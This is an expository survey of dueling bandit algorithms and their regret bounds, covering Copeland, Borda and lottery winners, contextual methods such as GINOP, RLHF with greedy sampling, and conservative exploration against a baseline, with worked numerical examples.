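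*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) proves that regret must grow at least as fast as log T and calculates the best possible constant. A learner that doesn't assume a Condorcet winner exists has more to check, even when there is one. In the earlier matrix, where item 1 wins 60% of its duels and the other three items form a 90% cycle, finding one defeat each for items 2, 3 and 4 is no longer enough to show that item 1 is best. The learner must also check item 1's record, because if item 1 lost to items 2 and 3, it would have one win and item 2 would have two.

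Komiyama and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. A faster version comes close. For random sets of 16 Microsoft rankers, the average coefficient of log T in the regret bound is 670 for the optimal algorithm, 730 for the faster one, and 880,000 for Copeland Confidence Bound. Actual regret differed much less than these guarantees. In one test with rankers, the faster version had less than a third of the regret of any other method.

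### Why Borda regret is higher

The Borda winner is easy to find with any ordinary bandit algorithm if the learner plays each item against random opponents, because the item's share of wins then estimates its average chance of winning. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* that regret would grow only as √T if it counted just the first item in each pair. But Borda regret normally counts both items, and the random opponent is often a poor one, which adds to the regret.

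*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves that this problem is unavoidable. In its example, half the items are good and half are bad. Any two good items tie, as do any two bad ones, and a good item beats a bad one with probability 0.9. The best item is a good one that beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε. Because it ties with the other good items, the learner can find it only by playing good items against bad ones, and each of these duels adds about 0.2 to the average regret.

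In an ordinary bandit, the learner can drop bad arms early, which makes later exploration cheaper. Here it can't, because only the bad items reveal which good item is best. The search takes about K/ε² duels and adds regret of the same order. If the learner instead settles for an arbitrary good item, its regret is of order εT. The two are equal when ε is (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order

K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

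Ignoring constants, with 10 items and a million rounds this is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for the √(KT) rate of an ordinary bandit.

Dueling-EXP3, an algorithm by Saha and colleagues, matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. It draws both items from the same probability distribution, which favors items with high estimated scores. It also sometimes picks uniformly at random so that it keeps testing items against weak opponents. Its expected regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), even if the preferences change from round to round.

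Comparing this rate directly with the logarithmic one for Copeland would be misleading, because the Copeland rate assumes a fixed matrix. With a fixed matrix, if the Borda winner's average chance of winning exceeds every other item's by at least Δ, a simple method has Borda regret of order (K/Δ²) · log T. It plays random pairs until one item is clearly best, then plays that item against itself. An ordinary bandit has K/Δ instead of K/Δ², and the extra factor of 1/Δ comes from using poor opponents.

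In the worst case, the Copeland winner is harder to find than the Borda winner. Whether an item beats an opponent 50.001% or 49.999% of the time makes almost no difference to its Borda score, but it changes its Copeland count by one win. If the learner doesn't have enough rounds to tell which is true, it may keep choosing the wrong item, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

### Learning the lottery

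The lottery doesn't have this problem, because a small change in the matrix has only a small effect on how often an opponent can beat it. Dudík and colleagues take the single item that would have done best against the learner's choices, and measure regret by how far its average chance of winning exceeds 1/2. In the example with 20 users, a learner that always plays D against itself adds 0.05 of regret per round, because B and C each beat D 55% of the time. A learner that draws both items from the lottery adds none on average.

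Two bandit algorithms that play against each other can keep this regret to about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Versatile-DB's square-root guarantee also covers this regret, and neither result requires a minimum gap. Unlike a learner that settles on one item, a learner that plays the lottery keeps getting information because its two independent draws can differ, as they do 34% of the time in the example.

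### Cyclic preferences in language model training

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a Bradley-Terry score to each answer and trains the model to produce answers with high scores. A single score can't represent a cycle of preferences, so some researchers instead look for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats, which is a Nash equilibrium of the same game.

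Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study this target with a model that describes each answer by a list of d numbers, φ. The probability that answer i beats answer j is

P(i,j) = σ(φ(i)ᵀ Θ φ(j)),

where σ is a link function and Θ is an unknown table of numbers whose entries change sign when we swap rows and columns. With two numbers per answer, (x, y), the expression in brackets can be x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j). Three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle, in which each beats the next about 70% of the time under the logistic link.

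Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the new model close to an earlier one or keeps its answers varied. Lee and colleagues show that the penalty also speeds up learning. With it, a small error in the estimate of Θ moves the equilibrium only slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error. If the error shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the round number, the squared errors add up to only about log T over T rounds, compared with about √T for the errors themselves.

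A learner that plays its current estimate of the equilibrium therefore has regret of order d⁴ · (log T)², provided that the answers vary enough to reveal all of Θ. Earlier proofs of such rates worked only for a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whereas this one covers any penalty that curves strongly enough. The bound grows as the penalty gets weaker, and without a penalty the guarantee is of order d²√T. Because of the d⁴ factor, the logarithmic bound is smaller than the d²√T bound only when T is large.

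## Choosing pairs when items are described by features

A preference matrix for a million items has about 500 billion free entries, and most of those pairs will never be compared. Learning one hidden score per item is also impractical if new items arrive every hour. But a shop or a film site usually knows some features of each item, such as its price, length or genre. If these features determine how much users like an item, the learner can learn how much each feature matters and use that to estimate how much users will like items that have never been in a duel.

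### Utilities from features

In the standard model, each item has a list x of d numerical features, and its utility is their weighted sum, u(x) = θ·x. The weights θ are unknown but the same for every item. Duels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so item x beats item y with probability σ(θ·(x − y)), where σ is the logistic function.

The four-item example fits this model with two weights. Let items 1 to 4 have features (2,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0), and let the weights be log 2 = 0.693 and log 3 = 1.099. The utilities are then the logarithms of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Item 1 differs from item 3 by (1,0), and item 3 differs from item 4 by the same amount, so duels between items 3 and 4 also help estimate P(1,3). A new item with features (1,1) would have a score of 6. A learner that knew the weights could predict, before the new item's first duel, that it would win 60% of its duels against item 1.

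In contextual dueling bandits, the features can also describe the user or the search query, and the items on offer can change from round to round. Regret in each round is normally the utility of the best item on offer minus the average utility of the two items chosen.

This model keeps several properties of the matrix setting. Preferences are reciprocal and don't change over time, and any increasing link gives strong stochastic transitivity, so every set of items has a best one. The model doesn't need a fixed list of items, but it assumes that the features determine utility exactly. If two items have the same features but users prefer one of them, a linear learner can't learn that preference from any number of duels.

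### The steepness constant

In *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan (2020) proved the first regret bounds for this problem that allow an unlimited number of items. Apart from logarithms, the bound for their simpler algorithm is of order d√T times a steepness constant. The bound for their second algorithm replaces d with √(d·log K), where K is the number of items on offer. With 100 features and a million items, this reduces the factor from 100 to about 37.

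The steepness constant is one divided by the smallest slope of the link function. (Some papers use κ for the slope and others use it for the inverse.) If utilities range from −S to S, the constant for the logistic link is

2 + e^(2S) + e^(−2S).

This is 9.5 for S = 1, 57 for S = 2, 405 for S = 3, and about 22,000 for S = 5, as given earlier.

The slope of the logistic link measures how much information a duel gives about the difference in utility between two items. If one item wins with probability p, the slope at that difference is p(1 − p). A duel between equal items therefore gives 0.25 units of information. If their utilities differ by 10, it gives about 1/5,500 as much, because the better item wins almost every time. The older proofs treat every duel as if it gave this little information. With ten features and utilities from −5 to 5, their bound exceeds the largest possible regret until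 about 485 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For some link functions, this pessimism is justified. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) constructs a link with the same small slope everywhere, even between equal items, and proves that regret must then grow as d√T times the steepness constant. The logistic link, however, is flat only for lopsided duels, and a successful learner mostly compares good items with each other, where the slope is close to 1/4. The paper's second algorithm estimates the slope of each duel separately, which removes the steepness constant from the part of the bound that grows with T.

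Switching to weak regret doesn't improve the growth rate in the worst case. In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) prove that weak regret, like average regret, must grow at least as fast as √(dT) on some problems. If each feature can be as large as 1 and the norm of the feature vector has no separate limit, it must grow at least as fast as d√T. The bounded weak regret of Winner Stays is consistent with this because that result is for a fixed preference matrix.

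### Three ways to pick a pair

A duel between items x and y provides information only about the weights' effect on the difference x − y. The learner keeps track of this in a table V, the sum of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over all past duels. Its uncertainty about a new pair is

√((x − y)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − y)),

which is small if past duels involved similar differences.

Suppose item 1 has won 57 of 100 duels against item 2, and item 3 has won 13 of 20 against item 4. The estimated weights are 0.619 and 0.956, so the estimated utilities of items 1 to 4 are 1.24, 0.96, 0.62 and 0. The uncertainty is 0.10 for items 1 and 2, but 0.45 for items 1 and 4, which haven't met. Let each pair's exploration bonus be three times its uncertainty. (The multipliers in the proofs are much larger.)

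One approach chooses a leader first and then a challenger. The leader is the item with the highest estimated utility, here item 1. The challenger is the item with the highest sum of estimated utility and bonus against the leader. Item 4 has 0 + 1.34 = 1.34, compared with 1.29 for item 3, 1.26 for item 2 and 1.24 for item 1 itself, so the learner plays item 1 against item 4. CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, also adds random noise when it chooses the leader, to imitate the random errors in users' choices. It works with other links too, such as the one from normal errors, but it must be given the correct link.

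Saha and Gopalan instead keep every item that could still be the best and compare the most informative pair among them. In the example, all four items remain. Item 4, for instance, stays because it trails item 1 by 1.24, less than the bonus of 1.34. The most uncertain pair is items 2 and 4, at 0.46, so the learner compares them. The learner ignores estimated utility when choosing among the remaining items, so it may show two poor ones.

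The remaining approach chooses both items together, picking the pair with the largest sum of estimated utilities and bonus. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this rule for linear utilities.

### Choosing both items with GINOP

Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend the joint rule to utilities that need not be linear. Their algorithm, GINOP, takes a set of possible utility functions as its input. In each round, it does the following:

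1. It finds the function û that best fits the past duels.
2. It keeps every function that fits them almost as well.
3. For each pair, it computes ω(x,y), the width of the range of values that the remaining functions give for u(x) − u(y).
4. It plays the pair with the highest û(x) + û(y) + ω(x,y).

With the numbers above, and the same bonus for ω, the totals are:

| Pair | Estimated utilities | Bonus | Total |
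|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |
| (1,2) | 2.19 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| (1,3) | 1.86 | 0.67 | 2.53 |
| (1,4) | 1.24 | 1.34 | 2.58 |
| (2,3) | 1.58 | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| (2,4) | 0.96 | 1.37 | 2.33 |
| (3,4) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.29 |

GINOP plays item 1 against item 4. Pairing item 1 with itself has the highest estimated utility, but its bonus is zero because under every function the difference in utility between an item and itself is zero. This discourages self-duels early on, when other pairs have large bonuses. With 100 times as many duels of each kind and the same estimates, every bonus would be a tenth as large, and GINOP would play item 1 against itself.

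The rule works because a duel can have high regret only if the learner is still very uncertain about it. Suppose GINOP plays x and y, and the best item is x*. The true lead of x* over y is at most û(x*) − û(y) + ω(x*,y), which is at most û(x) − û(y) + ω(x,y) because GINOP chose the pair (x,y) over (x*,y). In the same way, the true lead of x* over x is at most û(y) − û(x) + ω(x,y). When we average the two bounds, the estimates cancel, so the average regret of the round is at most ω(x,y).

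The paper allows an item to duel itself, but the argument also works if the two items must differ and the target is the pair with the highest total utility. Call the two best items a and b. If GINOP plays two other items, we compare a with one and b with the other, and the estimates cancel as before. If it plays a with another item y, then b's true lead over y is at most 2ω(a,y), so the average shortfall is again at most ω(a,y). As the bonuses shrink, the learner settles on a and b. A duel between them is less informative than one between items of equal utility, so the full regret bound would also depend on the gap between their utilities.

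### Duels compared with direct rewards

For linear utilities, GINOP's regret is at most of order

d√T + (steepness constant) × d³,

apart from logarithms. For other sets of functions, the eluder dimension takes over part of the role of d. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of duels in which each result could still surprise a learner that had predicted all the earlier ones well.

The first term has the same order as the best possible regret when the learner sees a numerical reward for each item it tries, so Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that duels are statistically as efficient as direct rewards. This conclusion concerns how fast regret grows in long games. With ten features and utilities from −5 to 5, the second term is about 22 million and stays larger than the first for nearly 5 trillion rounds.

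Duels can have an advantage over yes-or-no ratings. As a learner improves, it compares items that are nearly equal, where the logistic link is steepest. With ratings, if 99% of users press "like" on the best item, the slope there is only 0.01, so small differences in quality are hard to detect. In that case, the formula for logistic ratings gives a utility regret whose leading term is about five times as large as with duels.

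In simulations with 30 items, ten features and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than CoLSTIM, Saha and Gopalan's method and a version of Thompson sampling. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute this to the steepness constant, which inflates the other methods' bonuses and makes them explore too much. Simulations by Di and colleagues in 2023 support this explanation. When they tuned the width of every method's bonus, the joint rule and CoLSTIM did only slightly better than playing the most informative pair. The size of the bonus may therefore matter more than the rule for picking pairs.

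The joint rule also requires more computation. With a million items, it has to check about 500 billion pairs in every round unless there is a shortcut, so the size of the matrix is still a problem even though the learner needs far fewer duels. To avoid this, *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which estimates utilities with a neural network, chooses the leader first and then considers only K − 1 challengers.

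### Lopsided duels

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the steepness constant without assuming linear utilities. The paper calls a duel saturated if its outcome is almost certain. The result of such a duel hardly corrects the learner's estimate of the difference in utility, even if that estimate is badly wrong, because the true and estimated winning probabilities are both close to 1.

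The algorithm first picks the item a with the highest estimated utility. For each possible challenger b, it then calculates the most that the current estimate could understate b's utility relative to a's, under any plausible utility function. It doubles that amount, adds b's estimated utility, and picks the challenger with the highest total. This favors items that already have high estimated utility and may be much better than estimated, relative to a.

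The proof relies on both items being good, even for someone who cares only about the first. If the average regret is low, both items are close to the best one in utility and therefore close to each other, so the duel is informative. Low weak regret doesn't ensure this. For example, when utilities range from −5 to 5, playing the best item against the worst has no weak regret but provides almost no information.

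For linear utilities, the regret bound is of order √S·d√T plus a term that doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms. That term contains the square of the steepness constant and can be enormous. The table shows how long the game must be before each bound falls below the largest possible regret, with ten features, S = 5, and constants and logarithms left out:

| Method | Part that grows with T | Other part | Rounds needed |
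|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gopalan, most informative pair | steepness × d√T | – | 485 million |
| Di and colleagues, separate slopes | S^1.5 × d√T | steepness² × d²S² | 61 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | √S × d√T | steepness² × d²S² | 61 billion |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues, GINOP | d√T | steepness × d³ | 2.2 million |

Removing the steepness constant from the leading term therefore helps only in very long games, unless the other term is also small. When utilities range from −1 to 1, the constant is only 9.5 and the differences are much smaller.

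### Language models trained on comparisons

When developers train a language model on people's choices between two responses, the prompt is the context and the possible responses are the items. There are far too many possible responses to list in a preference matrix, so the learner has to use a function that can evaluate new ones.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the learner doesn't need an exploration bonus if training includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their method repeats four steps:

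1. It draws one response from the current model and one from the reference model.
2. It records which response the person prefers.
3. It fits a reward or preference function to all the comparisons so far.
4. It makes the new model the best one for that function, taking the estimates at face value.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(ηR),

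where R is the response's reward, between 0 and 1, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and their estimated rewards are 1 and 0. With η = 2, the new model gives the first response 88% of the time and the second 12%. If the estimates are wrong, the learner will still see the second response often enough to correct them. In general, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of e^η in either direction.

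The regret is at most of order e^η · log T times the complexity of the set of functions. With η = 10, e^η is about 22,000, and the model in the example would give the second response only about once in 22,000 draws. Weakening the penalty therefore raises this bound much as widening the range of utilities raises the older ones.

The log T rate isn't directly comparable with √T for duels without a penalty. Wu and colleagues measure regret after subtracting the penalty, and they count only the model that produces the first response, so poor responses from the reference model don't add to the regret. Lee and colleagues convert the guarantee into one without the penalty. Removing the penalty can add as much as D/η to the regret in each round, where D is the largest possible divergence from the reference model. A large η keeps this addition small but makes e^η very large. If η is half of log T,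 e^η is only √T, but the added regret can still total as much as 2DT/log T, which grows almost as fast as T.

The result also holds for general preferences, where the target is an equilibrium lottery. This version still assumes reciprocity but does not assume utilities or rankings, so it allows cycles. It also does not aim to settle on one item, because the best model under the penalty always mixes responses.

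In simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as methods with exploration bonuses. A later theoretical paper, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), finds that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, but extra exploration has the better one as the penalty weakens. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) argues for judging the same process by its final decision rather than by how closely the learner recovers the whole penalized model.

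### Exploring without falling below a baseline

Learners often replace a system that already works reasonably well, and users may leave if early exploration shows them two bad options. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) therefore limits how far the learner can fall below a trusted baseline. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item on offer, so it is at most 1/2. After every round, the scores of the better item in each pair so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

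Suppose item 2 is the baseline in the four-item example. Its score is 0.429, so with α = 0.1 the learner needs an average of at least 0.386. A duel between items 3 and 4 scores 0.333, which is 0.052 too low. A duel that includes item 2 but not item 1 scores 0.429, a surplus of 0.043. Eleven such duels make up for nine between items 3 and 4.

An ordinary bandit that runs out of surplus can play the baseline and observe the payoff, but a dueling learner that played the baseline against itself would learn nothing, and might have to repeat that duel for a long time. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with the promising item whose difference from it is most uncertain. This is safe because only the better item in the pair counts. The learner also keeps learning, because this pair is at least half as uncertain as the most informative pair it could have played.

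The linear algorithm MaxInP-BC proposes the most informative pair and plays it if a pessimistic estimate of the total score meets the constraint; otherwise, it plays the baseline pair. Its regret is of order d√T times the steepness constant, plus a term for the regret added by being cautious, which doesn't depend on the horizon. In the four-item example with α = 0.1, that term is about 24,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations, the algorithm always met the constraint with a moderate increase in regret, while the version without the constraint violated it early in nearly all settings.

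The method keeps the Bradley-Terry model and allows self-duels, but it assumes that the learner knows the baseline's score, or at least limits on it. This is information about the best item, which the learner hasn't yet found. The learner also can't determine the absolute level of utility from duels. Deb and colleagues show that a standard safety test for ordinary bandits, which relies on that level, can lead to regret that grows in proportion to T.

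The constraint, like weak regret, counts only the better item in each pair, so the learner may show item 4 next to item 2 any number of times. This makes the constraint a poor safeguard for a site where both places matter. If it counted both items, pairing the baseline with an uncertain item would no longer be automatically safe, and the learner might have to use self-duels instead.
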